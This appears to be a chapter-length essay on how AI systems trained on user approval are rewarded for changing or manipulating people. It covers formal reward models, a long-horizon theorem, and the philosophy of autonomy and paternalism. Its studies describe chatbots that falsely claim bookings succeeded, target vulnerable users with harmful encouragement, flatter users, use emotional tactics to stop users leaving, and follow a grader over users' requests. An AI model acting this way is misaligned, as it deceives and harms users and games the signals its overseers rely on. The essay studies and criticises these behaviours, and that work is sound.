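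A defender of the objective could reply that she is happier, and that an effective treatment for depression might produce the same numbers. That would be a good reply if a score of 20 meant the same thing in both states, but she may just be scoring more generously. Carroll and colleagues side with her own unanimous verdict, on grounds of autonomy.

### Letting the final self judge

Perhaps Bob should judge everything at the end, since people often understand a hard course or a painful operation better afterwards. The objective then becomes the sum of R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θ_H is Bob's final frame of mind. Bob scores every step from that frame of mind, including steps he lived through in a different one.

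This objective rewards influencing Bob even over a single step. If the system does nothing, Bob ends the step in his natural state and scores it at 10. If it shows him conspiracy content, he ends the step as a believer and scores it at 100. Bob in his natural state would hate this first exposure, but the objective doesn't count that because it uses only his preferences at the end of the step.

Over ten steps the different judges reach the following totals, by the author's calculation.

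| Who scores all ten steps | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy content throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob as a believer | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Scoring every step by the final self's wants also rewards converting Bob early. If the system left him alone for nine steps and converted him at the tenth, he would then, as a believer, score each of those nine steps at −100, and the overall total would be −800.

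A person's later judgment is a good guide when experience and reflection have formed it. Here, though, the system chooses which later self will judge, and the objective gives no weight to how it does so. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. Letting the initial self judge protects Bob, provided that he starts in his natural state, but it would also keep believers in their beliefs and push Parfit's poet into a life he dislikes.

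### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for the case in which the person scores each step as it happens. Roughly, if a change would permanently raise the average score the person gives, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy brings about that change.

To state it exactly, let θ₁ be her original state and θ₂ her changed state. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average score per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. It is the limit, as h grows, of the total over h steps divided by h. Let s₀ be the starting point and s′ the state of the world just after the change. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

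r̄(π, s′, θ₂) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₁) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes her. If this holds, the objective creates an incentive to influence her whenever the horizon H is large enough.

The proof constructs a policy that changes her as soon as possible and then follows π. Changing her takes a fixed number of steps, k, and those steps may score very badly. But their total score is fixed, so its effect on the average over h steps becomes negligible as h grows, and the long-run average is the same as if she had started out changed. That average is more than ε higher than the average of any policy that leaves her as she was. The lead in total score over h steps therefore grows roughly like εh and eventually exceeds any loss from the first k steps.

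Showing that a single horizon works against all the policies that leave her unchanged takes one more step. The published proof relies on there being finitely many of these policies, which is strictly true only of those that ignore how much time is left. A policy for a fixed horizon may act differently near the end. The conclusion still holds, because in a finite world without randomness any long history consists almost entirely of loops, and no loop that leaves her unchanged can have a higher average than the best policy that leaves her unchanged and ignores the time left.

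The theorem assumes that:

- the person has only two possible evaluations, and the world has finitely many states;
- nothing happens by chance, so each action has one certain result;
- the change happens only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach;
- once changed, she can never change back;
- her later scores are higher on average, by her own judgement at the time;
- the horizon is long enough, and later steps count as much as earlier ones.

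The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he reverts whenever the system does nothing. The arithmetic shows that influencing him is still rewarded, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

"Long enough" may be very long. In an invented example, someone scores 5 every week, and changing her tastes would raise this permanently to 5.1, but only after ten weeks at 0. She would lose 50 points and then gain a tenth of a point a week, so the change would raise her total only over horizons of more than 510 weeks, or nearly ten years. With a discount factor of 0.99 a week, it would not raise her discounted total over any horizon, because the later gains would count for too little to make up for the early loss.

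The requirement that her average score rises is also essential. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence earns 1 at every step, while leaving the person alone earns a small amount first, say 0.5, and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence is ahead after one step by 1 to 0.5, behind after two by 2 to 2.5, and ahead again after three by 3 to 2.5. The lead alternates forever because the long-run averages are equal. In another case, the benefits of influence wear off. The system loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

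### From the theorem to real systems

The theorem is about best policies in a small, fully known world. It does not imply that a trained recommender has found such a policy, or that people's tastes meet the condition.

There is evidence that online services can change people's states of mind. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering their news feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. But the theorem requires a lasting rise in the scores people give, and a shift in expressed emotion doesn't establish one. Carroll and colleagues regard it as an open question whether recommenders now in use learn to influence people in harmful ways that take a long time to work.

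The horizon of a real system is also hard to determine, because a system that seems to optimize only one step ahead may have an effective horizon as long as the period its predictions cover. In 2016, YouTube chose each video according to how long the user's whole session was likely to last. A program like this picks one video at a time and doesn't plan ahead. But if the company repeatedly collects data under the current program and retrains its predictions on them, each round improves the policy a little, and under favourable conditions the process ends at the policy that planning over the whole session would have produced. Those conditions include accurate predictions and users whose habits don't shift for other reasons, so a real service may fall well short.

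### Are Bob's numbers rigged?

A critic could say that the example works only because Carroll and colleagues picked convenient numbers. If the believer scored conspiracy content at 5 instead of 100, doing nothing would be optimal at every horizon, whether Bob judged each step as it happened or all of them at the end.

This is correct, but it affects only part of the argument. The situation is ambiguous because natural Bob prefers inaction and the believer prefers exposure, and multiplying either one's scores by any positive number doesn't change those preferences. The sizes of the scores matter only when an objective adds or compares scores from different selves. Scoring each step as it happens does this, and so does letting the final self judge, which compares the believer's total with natural Bob's.

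Giving both selves a fixed weight doesn't avoid the comparison. If natural Bob and the believer each count for half, showing conspiracy content scores (−100 + 100)/2 = 0 per step and doing nothing scores (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so equal weights favour exposure. Doing nothing wins only if natural Bob has more than about 65% of the weight, and nothing in the model determines how much weight he should have.

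Carroll and colleagues argue that people might plausibly report the numbers in their examples. Someone with strong views about conspiracy theorists could well say that he would hate to be shown conspiracy content, especially if he had become a conspiracy theorist himself. They present the examples as proof that each objective can fail and don't claim to show how often it does.

A different critic accepts the numbers but concludes instead that converting Bob is right if the believer's satisfaction is real. If conversion would be terrible, the critic argues, natural Bob should have given it a score far below −100. But to make doing nothing the better policy, he would have to score the first exposure below −800 over ten steps, and below −8,900 over a hundred. He would then be choosing his score to win the calculation instead of reporting how bad the exposure is. The believer could respond by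 raising his own scores, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

This critic must also assume that welfare is a sum over separate moments and that scores from different selves are on one scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Even if both are true, designers would still need a way to place Bob's two selves on that scale, and no current method of learning people's preferences comes close to doing this.

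### The same numbers for a welcome change

The more serious objection is that the model describes good changes equally well. The personal-trainer example is the same as Bob's case except for the story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can encourage her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores encouragement at −100. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and scores it at +100, and she wants the trainer to keep encouraging her even when she is tired and will resent it. If the trainer stops, she becomes tired again.

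Many people would side with natural Bob but with energetic Diana. If both judgements are right, no rule based only on the states, actions and scores can get both cases right. Suppose a program deals equally often with people like Bob and people like Diana, and its only information about them is the table of scores. It must treat them alike, so it will wrong one group.

Recovery from addiction can fit the same pattern. A smoker may hate every reminder during the first weeks after quitting and be grateful for them a year later. A gambling app that turns a reluctant player into an eager one can produce the same scores, even though his eagerness is the problem. Even Diana's case is not clear-cut. Carroll and colleagues point out that she may really not want to be bothered, and that ignoring this could be paternalistic.

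The objective rewards influence in all of these cases, so the objection doesn't refute that claim. But judging the influence requires facts that the model omits, such as whether the smoker asked for help or how the app won the player over. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could include such facts, but they expect it would be very hard to list them all for an open-ended service.

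One proposed extension would let people score the change from one cognitive state to another as well as the steps themselves. Alice could then say in advance that she does not want anyone to talk her out of caring about her health. This would record something important about her, but it would not end the disagreement between selves. Bob the believer may be glad that someone converted him, in which case his two selves would score the conversion differently.

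### Layers of wants

*Constructive Alignment* extends the dynamic-reward model by separating a person's beliefs from her preferences and dividing the preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of her identity, and abstract values. Alice can then crave a burger and care about her health at the same time, so a conflict between the two need not mean that one self has replaced another.

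The paper also distinguishes the system's actions, which its learned policy determines, from the features of the interaction that designers and institutions choose, such as the framing of options. This makes it easier to trace a change in someone's preferences to either training or a person's decision about the interface.

*Constructive Alignment* has the system maximise an estimate of the person's wellbeing, within limits on how it may change her, instead of looking for one correct judge. One limit, called reflective endorsement, requires that she not regret the course of events too much when she looks back from her final state. A policy must therefore pass a test in which the final self is again the judge. It would pass in the case of Bob the believer, since he has no regrets.

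A separate limit on factual error offers Bob better protection. It forbids policies that are expected to make the beliefs behind his preferences less accurate, and conspiracy theories usually would. But it protects people only from influence that works through false beliefs. The health assistant could soothe Alice without telling her anything untrue, by steering conversations away from her health until she cared about it less. She would have no regrets at the end. Soothing would also do well on a third limit, on conflict between the layers of her preferences, because it removes the conflict between what she craves and what she values, whereas coaching prolongs it. A limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences might stop the assistant, but *Constructive Alignment* leaves the size of that limit open.

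## What chatbots learn when users' approval stands for users' good

Like the makers of the health assistant, a company that runs a chatbot can't measure its users' wellbeing directly. But it has a record of what they clicked, so in practice the objective uses a proxy for wellbeing, such as a rating.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta chose a proxy for its assistant, Meta AI, to learn from. Han and colleagues wanted to learn from users because the paid annotators who usually judge replies may not share users' priorities. They chose the heart that users can attach to any reply. Hearts are clearly positive, and although only about one reply in a thousand gets one, Meta has enough users to collect plenty. Hearts were also correlated with users returning. When the share of replies that a new user marked with a heart on the first day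 was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds.

The choice of proxy affects what a system learns. *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a small robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall and learned from visitors how fast to speak and how much detail to give. The robot held 480 conversations under each of three rewards. The first gave it a point if the visitor rated it at least 6 out of 7, the second if the conversation closed with thanks or a goodbye, and the third if the visitor spoke at least twice. It came to favour different ways of speaking under each reward. Even the rating required the designers to choose a threshold. Visitors had rated earlier robots so generously that counting a 5 as a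 success would have made most conversations successful.

### Bad measurement and rewarded influence

An objective built on a proxy can go wrong in two ways. The proxy may mismeasure welfare, so that a reply that does people no good still scores well. Or the objective may reward changing people even when the measurement is perfect, as it did with Bob, whose scores were sincere. We can tell which fault is present by asking whether the incentive to influence people would disappear if a perfect measure of their welfare replaced the proxy.

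Suppose a travel assistant fails to book a flight but tells the customer that it succeeded, and the pleased customer gives it a thumbs-up. A perfect measure of her satisfaction would include how she feels when she arrives at the airport without a ticket, so lying would no longer earn a reward. Alice, however, ends up sincerely content, so even a perfect measure of her contentment would reward soothing her. To prevent that, the designers would have to change the objective itself.

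Both faults can occur in one case. If a chatbot talks someone into smoking and she gives it a thumbs-up that evening, the rating leaves out any later illness, which is a measurement error. But if she comes to love smoking more than she fears the illness, even a complete record of her life, scored by her final preferences, may score higher than if the chatbot had not persuaded her.

### An experiment with simulated thumbs

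Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when it is trained to win users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety and far weaker than the chatbots of 2026. Other language models played users with given backgrounds and simulated their reactions to each reply. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies marked good or bad. This method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users seldom compare two answers to the same question.

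The conversations fell into four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips, and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | No mention of an error that the user could not see | To claim that the booking had worked, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
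| Advice | A pleasant first experience of something harmful | To play down the drawbacks, so that the user was more likely to try it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model mostly behaved well, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because new behaviour could arise only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, and the best-scoring replies often contradicted the model's safety training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Llama-3-8B, learned similar behaviour.

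The settings differ in whether the score depended on changing the user. In therapy talk and politics, users rated a single reply and already had the wish or opinion that the chatbot endorsed, so agreeing was enough to score well, whatever it did to them afterwards. In the booking setting, the score depended on what the user believed about the booking. In the advice setting, it depended on what the user did, because a simulated user who had tried the harmful thing and enjoyed it rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, but it is their clearest example of an objective that rewards changing people's behaviour.

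### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone who asks a chatbot about drugs wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users were independent and disapproved of harmful advice, while the rest were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot and approved of such advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they wrote about themselves. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else proper advice. The chatbot could tell the groups apart just as well by differences other than how gullible the users sounded.

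An invented example shows why the objective rewards this. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% and 90% respectively. Giving everyone honest advice wins approval in 78.8% of conversations, and giving everyone encouragement wins it in 11.6%. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart does best, at 80.2%, by giving honest advice to ordinary users and encouragement to vulnerable ones. That is only 1.4 percentage points better than honesty for everyone, and a company watching average approval would take it for a small improvement.

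Standard tests also missed the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users did no worse than the original model on published tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy. Those tests contain few of the personal cues that trigger the harmful replies.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn what works on annotators in general but can't adapt to one person's weaknesses. A user who describes her life to a chatbot gives it the information it needs to adapt to hers.

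### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour did not fall much. Its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests still improved, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline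 ones that remained. In the other two settings, the judge often failed to detect the harm.

The booking setting shows how filtering out one harmful behavior can lead a chatbot to learn another. Once the judge rejected false claims of success, the chatbot stopped making them and learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user will eventually discover that she has no ticket, but she is less likely to realize that the chatbot talked her out of a trip because it couldn't book one.

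Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had never done in training. It nearly always justified encouraging harmful habits by appealing to users' own wellbeing, and it often proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. The researchers point out that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. But it does show that a chatbot can describe harmful advice in benevolent terms.

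The experiment's main weakness is that no real users took part. The researchers decided which users would approve of harmful replies, so the results show how such approval affects training but not how common it is. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough, and that asking real people to rate increasingly harmful advice would be unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct. The stakes in that study were lower, and the annotators were not seeking help for themselves.

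### Training on approval in real products

Meta has run a similar procedure on real users, with milder results. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, then used its predictions, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a much larger chatbot, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They made three versions, weighting hearts at 0, 0.1 and 0.3 while keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

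The version with the smaller weight earned 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the one with the larger weight earned 28% more, which is only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score fell by about 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. Safety also declined somewhat, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one.

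The chatbot also started saying goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training on hearts therefore encouraged goodbyes, although they were a sign of a good conversation rather than its cause.

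This was a measurement problem. The model predicted hearts well, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts across ten earlier chatbots. But hearts don't measure users' welfare, and Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at telling true statements from false ones.

Meta's aims were partly commercial. Han and colleagues write of giving users "utility, delight, and trust", but they chose hearts partly because hearts predict that people will keep using the product. The resulting objective encouraged the chatbot to cut conversations short. This shows that a designer's purpose, whether kind or commercial, does little to determine what a proxy will reward.

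On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and by 28 April it had begun to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included several changes, among them an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

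Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' ratings over the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call". Those ratings could hardly have exposed the problem, because users rate a model more favourably when it flatters them.

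The case is weaker evidence about causes than Meta's experiment. OpenAI changed the model's memory and its access to recent information at the same time as it added the extra reward, and it did not publish a comparison of versions with and without that reward. It also described its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI's stated aim was benevolent. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it wanted ChatGPT to be useful, supportive and respectful. It blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when flattery pleases people today but disappoints them next month. If flattery changes people so that they stay satisfied, the plan would not help, and a longer horizon can even strengthen the incentive to change them.

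### What flattery does to people

Flattery from a chatbot can change what people intend to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed an interpersonal conflict with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

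An exploratory analysis found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or how the conflict might look to them, which may explain the result. A company that scored chatbots on ratings, trust or return visits would favour the flattering one on each measure, so adding more signals of this kind would not correct the error. These signals also miss any harm to the other person in the quarrel, who never gets to rate the conversation. But the experiments measured intentions soon after a conversation, and some conflicts may be better left unrepaired.

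In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, other models read the conversations and rated how far each could lead someone to hold false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. A severe example is a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.

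Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to report it.

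About 0.3% of conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. That is well below the 2% in the simulated therapy sessions, and a person in crisis does not necessarily approve of harmful advice. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have around 300,000 such conversations.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly come to believe something false. They were far below average when users had acted on the chatbot's suggestions against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretting it.

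Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that users notice. Most users who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret. Like Bob after his conversion, they judged the conversation using beliefs they had acquired from it.

These ratings don't prove that the same users would have rated other replies lower than the disempowering ones. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and users who come for confirmation may be easier to please. In the most common pattern, users sought confirmation, received it and then built on it, so the distortion did not start with the chatbot alone. Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose during the year, especially from about June 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from changes in who left ratings and what they were willing to disclose.

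The researchers also tested whether the training process would favor disempowering replies, as users' ratings had. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those rated highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The reward model's benevolent objective did not reproduce the pattern in users' ratings, but it also gave a chatbot little incentive to avoid disempowering replies.

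### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

The commercial motive is clearer in companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner and earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when someone tries to end a conversation. In 200 conversations per app, a language model simulating a user exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

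In the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. The companion said that she was leaving too soon or that it needed her, hinted at something she would miss, or described grabbing her by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose.

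One wellness app is weak evidence for comparing motives. The audit also can't show what caused the replies. The companies may have trained or instructed their chatbots to prolong conversations, but a chatbot playing a jealous lover might also beg the user to stay because jealous lovers do so in the stories that language models are trained on.

De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect on real people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. After a friendly goodbye, participants stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The four other tactics also kept people longer than the friendly goodbye.

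Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people in the conversation. The promise of one more thing made them curious, while pushier replies made them angry, and they wrote back to object. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. An objective that counted messages would have scored those protests as engagement. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

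Customers punish companies for this when the tactic is crude. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked how likely they would be to give up the app. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the companion pleaded that it needed the user, and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm. The average was 43 after the promise of one more thing, no higher than after the neutral goodbye, although people did recognise the promise as more manipulative. A company that responded only to lost customers would drop the pleading and keep the tactic that holds people longest. The filter in the booking experiment similarly removed the lie and left the subtler discouragement.

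Anger and curiosity can make people stay a minute or two longer, but these experiments did not track anyone over a period of weeks, so they can't show whether such tactics keep people attached to an app or leave them worse off.

### Pleasing the user or pleasing the grader

A chatbot trained on approval might learn to please the person it is talking to, or it might learn to satisfy whatever assigns its score. These aims differ when a separate model does the scoring, as Meta's predictor of hearts did. Højmark and colleagues included a direct test of this difference in their experiments, in which late versions of o3 broke promises when they believed the grader rewarded doing so.

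The test used trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The invented documents for one copy of the model described a grader that preferred single marks and users who preferred double ones. The documents for another copy reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use single marks and the second will use double, regardless of what users want. Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three style choices and four stages of o3's training. They also set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership and against the requirements of an invented European law.

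Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model favored the grader more strongly as training went on, whichever party the grader was set against. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general. In one example the researchers selected, the user asked for an odd number, but a note visible to the model indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model followed the grader's preference instead of the user's request.

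OpenAI ran this stage of training to improve the model's abilities, so the results are not about training a model to benefit users or to retain customers. Højmark and colleagues also expect the tendency to vary with the situation. In ordinary conversation, a model may rely on simple habits that satisfy users. It may reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

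## When influencing people for their own good is acceptable

The objectives in the experiments so far counted money, votes or approval, but not a person's freedom to run her own life. One could object to the whole argument on these grounds. Anyone who cared about Alice would care whether she makes up her own mind, so a benevolent objective would include her autonomy, meaning her capacity to govern her life by her own judgement. On this view, an objective that rewards soothing her out of her worries is badly specified, and doesn't reveal a problem with benevolence itself.

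This objection has considerable merit, but how far it succeeds depends on what welfare consists of and how the objective accounts for autonomy.

### What each account of welfare rewards changing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) sorts theories of welfare into four families. Hedonic theories equate welfare with pleasure and the absence of suffering, and desire theories equate it with getting what one wants. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as close relationships or understanding, are good for a person even if she doesn't want or enjoy them. Perfectionist theories stress virtue and the exercise of human capacities, and for present purposes work much like objective-list theories.

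If welfare is pleasure, a system scores better by changing how people feel, and the truth affects its score only if they discover it. Soothing Alice counts as a success if any later illness reduces her pleasure less than worrying would have. The best policy might be to put people in Robert Nozick's experience machine, in which a person floats in a tank while experiencing what seems to be a wonderful life.

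If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, a system gains less by lying. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives the usual definition, under which a preference for something to be true is satisfied exactly when it is true, whether or not the person knows it or feels anything. If a travel assistant falsely tells a customer that it has booked her a seat on a flight, her desire for a seat is still unsatisfied. But a system can also satisfy desires by changing them to match the world, and the definition gives no reason to prefer changing the world instead.

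Some desire theorists count only what a person would want if they were rational and informed, which Li (2026) calls "ideal preferences" in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. This restriction probably protects Bob, who would be unlikely to want conspiracy theories if he were well informed. It protects Alice less, because she may know every relevant fact about fast food and simply no longer care.

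An objective list protects both of them if it includes knowledge and health, but it creates the opposite danger. A retired man might live alone, repair clocks and be content. If friendship is on the list, the objective rewards the system for getting him to socialize, including by changing his indifference to company.

### Desires that shrink to fit

In the essay *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if their circumstances have already shaped those wants. His example is La Fontaine's fox, who is nearly starving, can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, because the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences.

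An objective that counts frustrated desires gives the same score whether the fox gets the grapes or stops wanting them, and getting him to stop wanting them may be much easier. The system can do this without talking to him, by taking the option away and waiting, as the soup-making robot did when it blocked the plates. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, adaptation in Elster's sense happens unconsciously, as an escape from the pain of wanting something out of reach. The person therefore can't report it, and a satisfaction survey will show only that she is content.

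Not every desire that adjusts to circumstances is suspect. One of Elster's epigraphs is the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what one can't change. In another, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm remarks that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it didn't rest on an illusion about the grapes. If a runner loses a leg and deliberately takes up chess instead, knowing what she has lost, hardly anyone would call her contentment a sham. Her preferences arose differently from the fox's, but a count of satisfied desires leaves out that difference.

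### Autonomy as a good and as a limit

Suppose the designers add autonomy to the aim. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, does this formally by writing a person's welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is what she consumes, r is the rights she has over her own choices, and s is the institutions around her. Perrier argues that satisfying a want somebody induced in her is not equivalent to satisfying one she formed herself, which is the distinction the objection requires.

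But any term in a sum can be outweighed. Suppose the health assistant's score is Alice's satisfaction plus w times her autonomy, which runs from 0 to 1. Soothing her raises her satisfaction from 5 to 7 and cuts her autonomy from 1 to 0.5. The assistant gains 2 and loses 0.5w, so it soothes her if w is below 4. A larger weight raises the gain in satisfaction needed to outweigh her lost autonomy, but a large enough gain still outweighs it. With w at 6, the assistant leaves her alone until it finds a way of soothing her that raises her satisfaction to 9 for the same loss of autonomy.

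Perrier's model allows for this by dividing rights into two kinds, priced and protected. People can trade priced rights like any other good, but the model holds protected rights fixed and compares only outcomes in which they are the same. By design, Perrier's proof that markets are efficient therefore doesn't show whether people would have been better off giving up a protected right.

Giving autonomy an enormous weight helps less than one might expect, because promoting autonomy is different from respecting it. Promoting it means bringing about as much of it as possible, while respecting it means not violating it, even when a violation would produce more. Someone who promotes autonomy has a reason to trick one person if that keeps five others out of a cult. She also has a reason to deceive a young man about a drug that would destroy his mind, since he will then govern more of his own life.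 Someone who respects autonomy may warn, argue and plead in both cases, but she may not trick anybody. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin connects respect for autonomy with Kant, for whom overriding an adult's decision for her benefit treats her as a mere means to her own good.

Anyone who makes the objection has to treat autonomy either as one more good to maximise or as a limit on what the system may do. If it is a good to maximise, even a complete and benevolent objective will sometimes reward covert or unwelcome influence. If it is a limit, a system that keeps to it can't use such influence, however well that would score. But the protection then comes from the limit rather than from benevolence, and someone has to specify which influence the limit forbids.

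### Paternalism

Philosophers have mostly discussed that question under the heading of paternalism. On Dworkin's analysis, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if:

1. it interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote her good.

The first condition is the hardest to apply. Dworkin isn't sure, for instance, whether a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a suicidal husband limits his liberty at all. The second doesn't require X to act against Y's will, since Y may not know what X is doing. The third concerns X's reasons, so it is difficult to apply to programs. A health assistant may have no beliefs about Alice's good, but its makers do, so the charge of paternalism applies to them.

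John Stuart Mill held that society may compel an adult only to protect other people. He wrote that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" (quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism*, 2012). In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments behind this view. The first is the utilitarian argument that interference tends to do more harm than good. Dworkin points out that this can support only a presumption against interference, because interference may sometimes do more good. The second is that choosing for oneself has value in itself, whatever one chooses. Even this allows some interference, since Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery and so give up choosing altogether.

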